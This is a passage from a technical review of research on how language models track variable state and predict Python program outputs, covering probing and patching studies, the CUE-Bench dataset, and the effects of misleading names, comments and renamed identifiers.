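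One swap is also a very weak test of whether a model keeps a running state. Oh and Demberg found similar results after adding more boxes and a distractor swap, but a model doesn't have to combine the distractor with the relevant swap. It would have to combine two swaps involving the queried box, in the right order. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on long sequences of permutations, and those models learned to combine such steps. The evidence for retrieval at the question therefore describes how pretrained models handle short texts and doesn't establish a limit on what transformers can learn.

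### From boxes to reassigned variables

Almost none of this evidence comes from programs in which a variable changes:

| | Text | Changes before the question |
|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues | Variable assignments and arithmetic | None |
| Feng and Steinhardt | Sentences about people, countries and shapes | None |
| Prakash and colleagues | Sentences about boxes | None |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Sentences about boxes, music and other topics | None |
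| Tang and colleagues | Sentences about boxes | Objects put in, removed or moved |
| Oh and Demberg | Sentences about boxes | One swap |

Boxes are an imperfect model of variables. A box can hold several objects, while a variable holds one value. Putting a watch in a box doesn't remove the peach already there, but `x = 7` replaces the old value without naming it, so there is no word for the model to tag. Assignment can also copy a value, as in `b = a`, whereas moving an object removes it from the first box. The swap is the closest match, since it has a Python equivalent, `r, s = s, r`.

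Still, the box results suggest a useful test:

```
a = 3
b = 3
a = 7
print(b)
```

The answer is 3. If a model handled the new assignment to `a` by suppressing the number 3 everywhere, it would tend to answer 7. Comparing this program with one that starts with `a = 4` would show whether the shared value causes the error, because the answer is 3 in both.

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest direct evidence on reassignment. In one task, the model had to give the current value of a variable that was repeatedly reassigned among unrelated lines. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect when the variable never changed, but got worse as old values accumulated, even in prompts of the same length. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. In those cases it confused assignments to the same name, which is the ambiguity that `a = 3; a = 7` creates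 for binding IDs.

Extra old values could do this by taking attention away from the current one. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model copies each value with a probability equal to the attention on it, and that the current value gets ten times as much attention as each old one. With one old value, the model picks the current one 10/11, or 91%, of the time. With ten old values, it does so 10/20, or 50%, of the time, although nothing about the current value has changed.

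To test this inside Qwen, Guo and colleagues paired 120 failed prompts with versions that renamed the variable in the earlier assignments. In effect, `x = 3; x = 7` became `y = 3; x = 7`, with every number in the same place. Replacing the key vectors of the old assignments with those from the successful run closed about 49% of the gap between the scores of the current and old values. Replacing the keys of the current assignment did not help. Competition from the old assignments therefore caused much of the error.

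In a related task, with dialogues about changing preferences, probes could still read the current value when Qwen and Llama gave an old one, assigning it a mean probability above 80% in both models. Such a probe can't by itself establish that the models had the right value but failed to use it, as Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) explain in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Suppose a model always scores answer A at 0, and scores answer B at −1 when B is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always answers A, yet anyone who sees its scores can tell which answer is right. A probe that succeeds on the model's errors may therefore be reading something that is also present in its output scores. The key replacements are better evidence because they changed those scores.

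Studies differ on which old value models tend to return when they get a variable's current value wrong. In the reassignment task, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen favoured the most recent old value. With two old values, all 54 of its old-value errors returned the later one. With eight, 44% returned the latest, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 models and found that their errors tended to be the earliest values. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain the difference. A dataset should therefore record which old value a model returns as well as whether its answer is right.

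Reassignment also creates shortcuts for a generator to avoid. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) studies models that learn from text in which old values appear several times and the current value appears once. A model can find the answer by choosing the rarer value, without checking which assignment came last. It can also guess by distance if the last assignment is always nearly the same distance from the question. *Shortcut Before Circuit* reports that the maximum accuracy of a distance rule is 33% in its narrowest setting and 6% in its widest, and that models relied on the rule for thousands of training steps. Repeating current and old values equally often, and varying the distance widely, would make both rules much less useful.

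Recent models handle simple reassignment much better. Guo and colleagues found that when a variable had 256 old values, GPT-4o returned one of them on 32 of 36 prompts even when it reasoned briefly in writing, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. Logs in which each change depends on earlier ones were much harder. After 2,048 transfers among 16 slots, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly named the contents of a slot in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, though both got all 40 right when the prompt gave the final state. A reassigned variable's value is on the last line that assigns it, so a model can retrieve it when asked. In a transfer log, the last line that mentions a slot gives only the latest transfer, and the model still has to work out what the other slots held at that point.

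## When the answer forms across the layers of a code model

When no line of a program contains the answer, a model has to compute it across its layers. *From Brewing to Resolution* tracks this computation with two tests at each layer. The first checks whether a probe can read the answer from the model's activations at that layer. The second checks whether the remaining layers can produce the answer from those activations without access to the code. On average, the first test succeeds many layers before the second.

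### CUE-Bench

The researchers built a dataset for these tests, CUE-Bench, which contains 24,300 short Python programs. Every answer is a single digit, and every prompt ends with the quotation mark just before it:

```
def process(x):
    return x

result = process(7)
# The value of result is "
```

The next token should be 7, so the model has to answer without writing any reasoning.

The dataset has six families of 4,050 programs each. Value-tracking programs pass a digit unchanged through functions, containers or methods. Computing programs do several steps of arithmetic, and conditional programs choose a branch. Function-call programs change a value inside up to three nested functions. The last two families perform the same repeated updates, one with a loop and the other with every pass written out. The generator picks names at random from lists of common programming names and runs each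 program to check its answer. But it doesn't make all digits equally common as answers. Loop programs mostly return 3 to 6, so a probe can beat random guessing just by learning which digits are frequent.

This pair, with its variables renamed, shows the two forms of a loop:

```
# loop
def step(n, first, second):
    u = first
    v = second
    for i in range(n):
        u, v = v, u + 1
    return u
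result = step(4, 3, 4)

# written out
def step():
    u = 3
    v = 4
    u, v = v, u + 1
    u, v = v, u + 1
    u, v = v, u + 1
    u, v = v, u + 1
    return u
result = step()
```

Starting from (3, 4), the updates give (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6), so both programs return 5. Each pair of updates adds 1 to both variables, so a model could also get 5 by adding 2 to the starting 3, without computing the intermediate values. Neither test would detect this, because both check only for the final answer.

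### Readable and usable answers

Both tests use the residual stream at the final token, here written h<sub>ℓ</sub> for layer ℓ. The first is a linear probe, trained separately for each layer and family:

p<sub>probe</sub> = softmax(W<sub>ℓ</sub>h<sub>ℓ</sub> + b<sub>ℓ</sub>)

The softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probe chooses among eleven classes, the ten digits and "not a single digit". The researchers used similar programs with longer answers as training examples for the last class. If the probe picks the correct digit at a layer, the answer is readable there.

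The second test, context-stripped decoding, works like activation patching. The researchers run the whole program and save h<sub>ℓ</sub>. They then run a prompt that contains only the question, `# The value of result is "`, and overwrite its final-token vector at layer ℓ with the saved one. The remaining layers process this vector without access to the code and produce a score for each token. Finally, the researchers subtract the scores that the question produces by itself, which removes any general preference for certain digits:

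p<sub>stripped</sub> = softmax(z<sub>patched</sub> − z<sub>question</sub>)

The answer counts as usable at the first layer where both tests give the correct digit. If the probe first reads 5 at layer 4 and both tests first give 5 at layer 14, the gap is ten layers.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the 28-layer model that the researchers studied most closely, answers became readable about 14% of the way through the layers and usable about halfway. The gap averaged 10.7 layers, or 38% of the model's depth, among programs whose answers became both readable and usable. Across 16 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of the depth.

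The early readings need caution because a probe can get the value-tracking example right just by detecting the only digit in the prompt. Answers in that family became readable at about 7% of the depth, around the second layer, probably more because the digit was present than because the model had followed the function calls. In their own experiments, Ravulapalli and Chadha guard against this problem by comparing a probe's accuracy with the chance of guessing correctly among the values in the prompt, which is 100% for `process(7)`.

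Taking the first correct layer also gives the probe many chances to be right by luck. A probe that predicted one of ten digits at random at each layer would be right at least once in the first four layers 34% of the time. When the researchers required correct readings at two or three consecutive layers, the average gap stayed at around ten layers, so isolated lucky guesses don't explain the gap. However, a probe that repeatedly predicts a common digit could still pass this stricter test.

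Stripping the context removes code that attention heads in later layers could otherwise still read. An intermediate state may therefore fail the stripped test because the model hasn't finished its computation and would normally read the code again. *From Brewing to Resolution* describes the gap between the probe's success and the stripped test's as a stage in which the model converts an answer it already has into a usable form. But the model may still be computing the answer, and the probe may be predicting it well from the inputs.

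Whether a state is usable also depends on the exact prompt. The researchers also moved states into a slightly different prompt, which asked for the value of `x`, without subtracting any scores. States from the first usable layer produced the correct token in 20% to 44% of cases, depending on the family, compared with 3% to 18% for states from two to eight layers earlier. The difference is good evidence that something changes around that layer, but most of the "usable" states failed in this test.

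The subtraction may cause some failures too. The model still gave the right output for about 18% of the programs whose answers never became usable. In those cases, stripped decoding at the final layer gave the correct digit only 28.4% of the time. By the published formula, no layers remain to run at that point, so the patched scores should match the model's normal ones. The disagreement must therefore come from subtracting the question's scores or from how the test groups tokens into classes, not from missing code.

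The dataset does avoid a different ambiguity found in written reasoning, where the answer a model is about to mention may not be the one it eventually gives. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested probes on two model families just before a model mentioned a possible answer in its reasoning. The probes recovered that answer far more accurately than the final one, although a test with another model and task had the opposite result. In CUE-Bench, the next token is the final answer, so the two are the same.

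### Four outcomes

*From Brewing to Resolution* sorts programs by whether the answer ever became usable and what happened next:

- **Resolved:** the answer became usable, and the model's output was right.
- **Overprocessed:** the answer became usable, but the output was wrong.
- **Misresolved:** the answer never became usable, and stripped decoding settled on one digit in the last quarter of the layers, with an average probability of at least one half.
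- **Unresolved:** the answer never became usable, and no digit reached that probability.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, leaving out the 2.7% of programs whose answers the probe never read correctly:

| Share of programs (%) | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value tracking | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Conditional | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
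| Loop | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| Loop written out | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |
| Function call | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
| Computing | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |
| All | 41.5 | 26.4 | 8.5 | 23.7 |

Distractors lowered the resolved share even when the program only passed a value along. In value tracking, the share fell from 86.6% with no unused arguments or fields to 61.8% with two per function or class. It also fell from 77.5% with one level of nesting to 63.4% with three.

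The overprocessed programs are the most surprising, because the model apparently had the right answer and then lost it. To test this, the researchers mixed the state from the first usable layer into the state two layers later, in a ratio of 30 to 70. This corrected 47.8% of a sample of these failures on average, so the earlier state carried useful information. But the same change could also break correct answers. In the computing family, it corrected 39.6% of the wrong outputs but left only 60% of a sample of right outputs correct.

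In 82 overprocessed programs that the researchers examined more closely, the wrong digit typically overtook the right one at about layer 22. Attention was responsible for this more often than the MLP in this model, whereas the MLP was mainly responsible in the Llama and DeepSeek models. Removing attention's push towards the wrong digit corrected 17% of the 53 cases that the researchers attributed to attention, while removing a random direction corrected none.

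The model's output scores may still contain the right answer after another digit scores higher. Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for this in wrong answers from Pythia-1.4B on a task that pairs names with words. A classifier trained on the final state recovered the right word in 14% of 193 errors, no better than the 18% for a classifier trained on the model's own scores for the candidates. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the last layers erased the right one.

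### Loops and written-out updates

The answer became readable at 10.2% of the model's depth for loops and 14.8% for written-out updates, a difference of little more than one layer. The two forms differed more in how often the answer then became usable, which happened in 66.6% of loop programs (resolved and overprocessed combined) but only 54.7% of written-out ones. With two variables, as in the `step` example, 23.5% of loops were unresolved, compared with 53.6% of the written-out versions.

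The researchers compared 107 two-variable pairs to find where the two forms diverge. The scores were nearly the same through layer 21, then the correct digit scored increasingly higher in the loop version. By layer 26, the digit's logit was 2.76 higher in the loop version than in the written-out version, and the MLP contributed most of the difference added at that layer.

They then took 70 pairs in which the model got the written-out version wrong and replaced some of its activations with those from the matching loop:

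| What they moved | Gap in the correct digit's logit closed | Wrong outputs corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output, layers 25 and 26, matching loop | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
| MLP output, layer 26, matching loop | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
| Attention output, layer 26, matching loop | 10.9% | 0 of 70 |
| MLP output, layer 26, unrelated program | 29.5% | 0 of 70 |

The transplant closed most of the gap but corrected few outputs because the gap measures only the correct digit's score, which can rise while a wrong digit still scores higher.

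The controls show that the MLP matters more than attention at layer 26, but they are less convincing evidence that the loop matters. The unrelated program supplied only one layer, so the fair comparison is between its 29.5% and the matching loop's 59.8%, which is about half the effect. The matching loop also has the same answer as the program that receives its activations, and layers 25 and 26 are close to the output, so the transplant may just carry over the correct digit, whatever code produced it. An MLP output from a different program with the same answer would be a better control.

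### Do loops do better because they are familiar?

Models have presumably seen many more `for` loops than runs of identical update lines, so familiarity is a tempting explanation. The study didn't vary how common the code was, and the results for different numbers of passes fit the idea poorly:

| Resolved (%) | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 36.2 | 45.1 | 24.9 |
| Written out | 46.1 | 27.9 | 11.8 |

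The written-out program, the less familiar form, did better with two passes, and the loop did better only with three or four. Each extra pass adds a line to the written-out program but not to the loop, so length and the number of similar lines could explain at least part of the pattern. Familiarity might also help more on harder programs, but that wouldn't explain why the loop did worse with two passes.

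The forms also put the starting values in different places, which affects where a transformer can compute with them, even when the operations are the same. In the `step` example, the loop version has these values in the function call, right before the question, while the written-out version has them at the top of the function. The model can't attend to later text, so its activations at the loop's update line can't encode any value of `u` or `v`. It has to do all the work on those values at the call or in the question. In the written-out version, the activations at each update line could store a running value.

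The best-known loop of this shape computes Fibonacci numbers with `u, v = v, u + v`. A model that mistook the example for the Fibonacci loop would get 18 instead of 5, though familiarity with loops in general might still help. A fairer test would pass the starting values as arguments in both forms, give the programs similar lengths, and compare common and rare ways of writing the same loop.

The comparison still suggests where the extra errors from unrolling code arise. For this model, most of the difference appears after the probe can read the answer. If unrolling prevented the model from extracting the inputs, the probe should succeed much later or less often.

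### Arithmetic steps and nested calls

Longer calculations and deeper function calls both lowered accuracy, but they changed the four outcomes differently:

| Share of programs (%) | Resolved | Usable at some layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 arithmetic steps | 42.6 | 68 |
| 4 arithmetic steps | 12.6 | 60 |
| 1 function call | 61.1 | 78 |
| 3 nested function calls | 2.5 | 40 |

*From Brewing to Resolution* concludes that arithmetic mainly causes trouble after the answer becomes usable, while nested calls mainly cause trouble before that point. With more arithmetic, the answer became usable nearly as often, but the model lost it more often afterwards, and the overprocessed share rose from 25.4% to 47.5%. With deeper calls, far fewer answers ever became usable, and the unresolved share rose from 19.1% to 57.4%.

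That conclusion leaves out a large part of the effect of nested calls. The answer became usable in 40% of three-call programs, but only 2.5% of three-call programs ended with the right output. That is about 6% of the programs whose answer became usable, compared with 78% for one call and 21% for four arithmetic steps. Deeper calls therefore seem to cause failures both in forming a usable answer and in turning it into the right output. Some of the 40% may be accidental, since the definition of a usable answer requires the two tests to agree on the right digit at only one layer.

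Nested-call programs also vary in more than the number of calls. In the hardest example, each function tests an argument to determine what to add or subtract, and each has two unused parameters. The value goes from 2 to 4, then 5, then 6. A failure could come from any of the three tests or from following the value through the calls. Programs with branches in their functions were the hardest in the family, with 10.8% resolved, so the drop isn't purely a problem of passing values between functions.

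### Probing what a variable is for

A reader who recognises a loop often knows each variable's job before working out its value. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested whether models represent these jobs. They used eleven variable roles that Jorma Sajaniemi described in research on how people understand programs. In a loop that runs `total += x`, `total` is a gatherer because it accumulates the effect of successive values. A counter that goes up by one is a stepper, and a variable that keeps the largest value so far is a most-wanted holder.

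They wrote rules that detect the roles from a program's structure and applied them to 126,926 files of real code in five languages. To test the probes, they matched each variable that has a role with a similar variable in the same language that lacks it, which produced 4,238 pairs. They used five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

In `total += x`, the variable name comes before the operation, so the vector at `total` can't contain the result of the addition. Vasson and colleagues therefore mentioned the variable again after the line, as in `print(total)`, and probed the vector at that second mention.

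The probes scored a variable with a given role above one that lacked that role about 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing the variables' names with neutral ones lowered this by less than two points, so the probes' accuracy didn't depend mainly on names like `total`. The surrounding code still contained other clues, including comments and the names of other variables.

Edits that change a variable's role are a harder test. For example, replacing `total += x` with `total = x` turns a gatherer into a variable that just holds the latest value. On 1,698 such edits, which language models had reviewed, the probes scored the original above the edited version 81% to 88% of the time. A simple classifier that used only the preceding text did so 75% of the time. But the probes still wrongly assigned the edited variable its old role in 68% to 71% of cases. Their scores for that role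 usually fell, but often not enough to change the classification, probably because the edit leaves most of the familiar surrounding code unchanged.

The role labels are also imperfect. On 660 variables chosen to include difficult cases, a human annotator agreed with 85.5% of the roles the rules assigned, but the rules missed about a third of the roles the annotator found.

Vasson and colleagues also tried to change roles while models wrote code. In Gemma 2 2B, removing directions associated with a role made that role disappear in 41 of 91 cases, but only two of those 41 programs passed their tests. Across the three models tested, programs that changed the role and still passed their tests were not clearly more common than with random directions. These experiments do not show whether models use role information when they predict a program's output.

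Even a perfect role probe would not show that a model represents a variable's value. Both `total += x` and `total = x - total` combine the old total with a new number, so `total` would probably count as a gatherer in both. A model could represent the role correctly for `total = x - total` and still output the plain sum.

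## Misleading names and comments in output prediction

Programmers often describe what code does in a function's name, so a model may be able to guess an output without following the code at all. The guess is wrong when the name doesn't match the code:

```
def is_even(n):
    return n % 2 == 1

print(is_even(4))
```

The program prints `False`, because the remainder of 4 divided by 2 is 0, not 1. Anyone who saw only the name and the input would expect `True`. Python ignores the meaning of a name, so renaming the function to `f` would not change the output. But most functions called `is_even` in a model's training data do test for even numbers, so the name is usually a good predictor of the output. The model's answer therefore depends on whether the name or the code influences it more.

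### Forty-five programs in three versions

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, built 45 sets of short Python functions to test this. Each set has a consistent version, one with a changed cue (a word in a name or comment) and one with changed code. In their published example, the cue changes from "even" to "odd", or a 0 in the code changes to 1. Written as function names, the three versions would look like this:

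| Version | Name | Code | Output for 4 | Answer the name suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | `is_even` | `n % 2 == 0` | `True` | `True` |
| Changed cue | `is_odd` | `n % 2 == 0` | `True` | `False` |
| Changed code | `is_even` | `n % 2 == 1` | `False` | `True` |

Each change keeps the number of tokens the same in every model, so that positions line up for patching. The four models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered directly:

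| Correct outputs (%) | Consistent | Changed cue | Changed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9 | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 64.4 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8 | 35.6 | 33.3 |

Accuracy fell by 39.7 points on average. Abdelsalam and colleagues also checked whether each wrong answer matched the misleading cue, because a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show that the cue caused the errors. For example, if a function called `sum_list` actually multiplies 2, 5 and 4, the output is 40, but the name suggests 11. A model that answers 11 has followed the name, while one that answers 20 has probably multiplied incorrectly. Up to 49% of a model's answers followed the misleading cue, and these answers often outnumbered the correct ones.

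When a function has only two possible outputs, this check can't distinguish errors caused by the misleading name from other errors. The only wrong answer to `is_even(4)` is the one the name suggests, so a model that guessed at random would appear to follow the name half the time. The consistent versions, in which the name matches the code, give some idea of how often the models fail without a misleading name. Mistral got 27% of those wrong.

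The rates also don't estimate how often names mislead models in ordinary code. Abdelsalam and colleagues kept a conflicting program only if at least one of the four models followed its cue after getting the consistent version right, which guaranteed an average rate of at least 25% across the models. This selection suits patching, which needs programs where the conflict changes the answer. Conflicts in real code are also often subtler, such as a comment that is out of date for one rare input.

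### Tracing the conflict through the layers

In the patching experiment, Abdelsalam and colleagues copied activations in both directions between the consistent version and each conflicting one. Their recovery score is the usual rescaled logit difference between the two competing answers. A score of 0 means the patch left that difference unchanged, and 1 means it closed the whole gap between the two runs.

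A very small gap would make the score unreliable. If the two runs' logit differences were only 0.05 apart, a trivial shift of 0.03 would count as a recovery of 0.6. Abdelsalam and colleagues therefore required a gap of at least 0.1, and they ignored positions with a recovery below 0.3. These are the medians for 720 runs on models with 28 or 32 layers:

| Position | Layer with the highest recovery | Recovery |
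|---|---|---|
| Changed name, comment or code | about 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens in between | 10 to 11 | 0.52 |
| Final token | 23 to 26 | 1.00 |

High scores at the changed tokens and the final token are mostly expected in any patching experiment, so the high-scoring intermediate tokens are more informative. Half of the runs had at most one of these, so the information about the conflict was concentrated in very few places.

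In one of Qwen's runs, the intermediate token was the `0` in the parity test. Only the cue differed between the two programs, so the vector at `0` could differ only because attention had carried information from the cue. So by the middle layers, the model had brought the meaning of the cue to the part of the code that the cue contradicts. The vector there could contain the idea of "odd", a preference for `False`, or a sign that the cue and the code disagree. The patch moves all of these together, so it can't show which of them the vector contains. It also doesn't identify the attention heads or MLPs involved. The figure of 0.52 partly reflects the threshold, since only tokens that reached 0.3 were counted.

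### Did the model compute the right answer first?

A model that answers `True` to the opening example may never have worked out that the code returns `False`, or the name may have overridden the correct result. The patching results don't show which happened.

If a patch from the consistent program into the `is_odd` program restores the correct answer, `True`, the model might have got that answer from the code. But the name `is_even` in the consistent program also suggests `True`, so the patch could have only replaced a misleading name with a helpful one.

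Pairs with changed code are more useful here because both programs use the same name. If the model's logits for the two answers differ between the programs, the difference must come from the code, even if the model predicts the answer the name suggests in both cases. However, the model might only be reacting to an unusual `1` after `is_even`, without computing the result.

A probe could test this more directly. Researchers could train it to read the code's result from the model's activations, using programs in which the name is wrong half the time so that it doesn't reveal the result. They could then apply the probe to programs where the model followed a misleading name. If the probe found the correct result in the middle layers, and strengthening that signal changed the model's answer, the model probably computed the result but failed to use it.

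### Removing names

Taking meaningful names away tests how much models gain from them. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, renamed everything in 37 programs from ClassEval, a collection of Python classes, and 96 from LiveCodeBench. They used four kinds of new name: plain placeholders such as `var1`, strings of look-alike characters, terms from unrelated fields such as medicine, and names that describe the wrong behaviour. The models reasoned in writing before answering. These are averages for GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick:

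| Correct outputs (%) | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Unrelated terms | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval | 85.1 | 81.4 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 90.4 | 83.5 | 76.3 | 81.1 | 87.2 |

Misleading names hurt output prediction much less than look-alike names did, and on LiveCodeBench they hurt it less than any other kind. Look-alike names suggest no wrong meaning, but they are hard to tell apart, so a model can easily retrieve the value of the wrong variable. Their effect is probably a failure of variable binding. Misleading names may have done little harm because these programs were complex. A name can suggest the exact output of a simple call like `is_even(4)`, but a wrong idea of what a long function does rarely suggests an exact output.

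Names can also help a model recall answers it saw in training. Le, Pham and colleagues gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model returned the output for the published input instead. GPT-4o did this on 13 LiveCodeBench samples with the original names, 5 with look-alike names and 2 with misleading names. The counts are small, but they suggest that renaming lowers accuracy partly because it makes memorised answers harder to recall.

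Names also matter more when they are descriptive. In *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), replacing names with placeholders lowered the average score of 17 models by 2.4 points on CRUXEval, where every function is already called `f`, and by 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench, where function names are meaningful.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared uninformative and misleading names on 20 short functions, which 50 students had also worked through:

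| Correct outputs (%) | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |

Both models are small reasoning models. Removing the names barely affected them, but misleading names lowered each model's score by about 10 points or more. Missing information can't explain that loss, so the wrong meanings must have interfered. Most of the larger model's loss was on JavaScript, where it fell from 58% with uninformative names to 38% with misleading ones. On Python it fell from 70% to 65%. Each language had only ten functions, so a few unusual ones could account for the larger drop on JavaScript.

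The most experienced students did better with misleading names (56%) than with the original names (40%). Le, Nguyen and Nguyen think this suggests that experts reason from the code's structure. The evidence is weak because, judging from the percentages for the two languages, it includes only 27 expert answers with misleading names.

### Exchanging the names of built-in functions

An older test changed what familiar names refer to. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, put a line like this before each of 1,000 functions from GitHub:

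```
len, print = print, len
```

After the line `len, print = print, len`, `len` prints and `print` measures length. The line has the same form as a swap of two variables, but both names have strong usual meanings. The models had to choose between a function's original body, which was now wrong, and a version with the two names exchanged. Every model assigned a higher probability to the wrong body on every example, and in some families the preference was stronger in larger models. Chat models asked to pick the correct version did so at most 18% of the time.

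The test measures whether a model recognises correct code, not whether it predicts output, and the probability scores exaggerate the failure. Ordinary code is so much more probable than code with swapped names that a model could account for the swap and still prefer the ordinary version. Comparing the scores with and without the first line, which swaps the names, would show whether the swap had any effect.

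Not all language models fail this way. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini still scored under 2%, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 94% on a tenth of the test set.

### False comments and reasoning models

Lam and colleagues also added false statements to CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench programs, either as comments that misdescribed individual lines or as plausible hints that contradicted the program's behaviour. When models answered directly, false comments lowered their scores by a relative average of about 24%, and false hints by about 20%. When models wrote out their reasoning, the losses were 15% for comments and 6% for hints.

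Telling DeepSeek V3 to ignore comments helped much only when it could reason in writing. In that condition, false comments lowered its LiveCodeBench score from 92% to 70%, and the instruction raised it to 82%. When the model had to answer directly, false comments lowered its score from 68% to 40%, and the instruction raised it only to 42%. A model that has to answer in a few tokens may be unable to stop comments from influencing its computation, even if it can follow the instruction in principle.

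*TREAT* (2025) repeated these tests on newer models:

| Share of original score lost (%) | False comments | False hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| o4-mini | 13.6 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 27.6 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer | 30.5 | 20.7 |

Misleading names and comments barely affected the best reasoning models of 2025, but the results for o4-mini and Qwen3 show that the ability to reason wasn't enough by itself to prevent errors.

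Written reasoning also shows that a false hint can undermine a correct calculation. QwQ-32B reached the correct answer to one LiveCodeBench problem, noted that a false hint contradicted it, and repeated the calculation many times before finally writing "Hmm" thousands of times. Lam and colleagues found such runaway reasoning in only 4 of 479 problems. These cases don't show that the same thing happens inside a model that answers directly.

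No published test appears to have measured how misleading names affect output prediction in the strongest models of 2026. The nearest evidence is from a different task, reconstructing deliberately obscured code, where *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names. A model can keep a wrong name without being misled by it, so this doesn't show that Opus would predict the wrong output.

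### When following the name is sensible

Names are usually informative, so relying on them is often a good policy. Human programmers also use names and are sometimes misled by them. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a program's names are taken from another program, models' descriptions of it shift towards that other program. The paper doesn't conclude that models should ignore names. Names also had little effect when the answer was easy to read from the code. When nearby lines made a variable's type clear, three models' scores on identifying that type changed by at most about three points if the variable's name was missing or misleading.

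A simple calculation shows why a model might trust a name over its own reading of the code. Suppose that names are right 99% of the time, and that a model answering directly computes a true-or-false result correctly 90% of the time. When the two disagree, one of them must be wrong:

- The name is right and the computation is wrong: 0.99 × 0.10 = 9.9% of all cases.
- The name is wrong and the computation is right: 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.9% of all cases.

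The name is then eleven times more likely to be right. If the model's computation were right 99.99% of the time, the computed answer would be about a hundred times more likely to be right than the name. A model that weighed the two this way would rely less on names as its computation became more reliable, which is consistent with the smaller losses when models write out their reasoning. It would also do badly on the programs that Abdelsalam and colleagues built, because whenever a name or comment in them conflicts with the code, the code determines the output.

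The name may also correctly describe what the programmer wanted. If a function called `is_even` returns `n % 2 == 1`, the code most likely has a bug. Abdelsalam and colleagues acknowledge that neither the code nor its names and comments are automatically authoritative, and they call sensitivity to names and comments "both useful and hazardous".

In the second experiment, the same models wrote three tests for each function, and a test counted as correct if the function passed it. Misleading cues lowered the pass rate by 18.5 to 43.9 percentage points, and 18% to 42% of the tests followed the misleading cue. But this scoring counts a test that expects `is_even(4)` to be `True` as wrong when the faulty function fails it, even though a programmer would want that test because it reveals the bug.

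Other tests, up to 15% of the total, could not reveal the bug because the function's name and its code implied the same output. For example, a function called `largest` that actually returns the smallest number still gives the correct answer for `[5, 5]`.

In output prediction, the correct answer is what the program prints, regardless of what the programmer intended. A model that follows a function's name instead of its code is wrong even if the mismatch is a bug. Researchers could test whether a model knows the difference by asking what the function returns for 4, and then what the programmer probably meant it to return. A model that answered `False` and then `True` would have kept the code's result separate from the name's meaning. One that answered `True` to both might have noticed the conflict and assumed that the first question was about the intended behaviour, so that question should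 state that the code may contain a bug.
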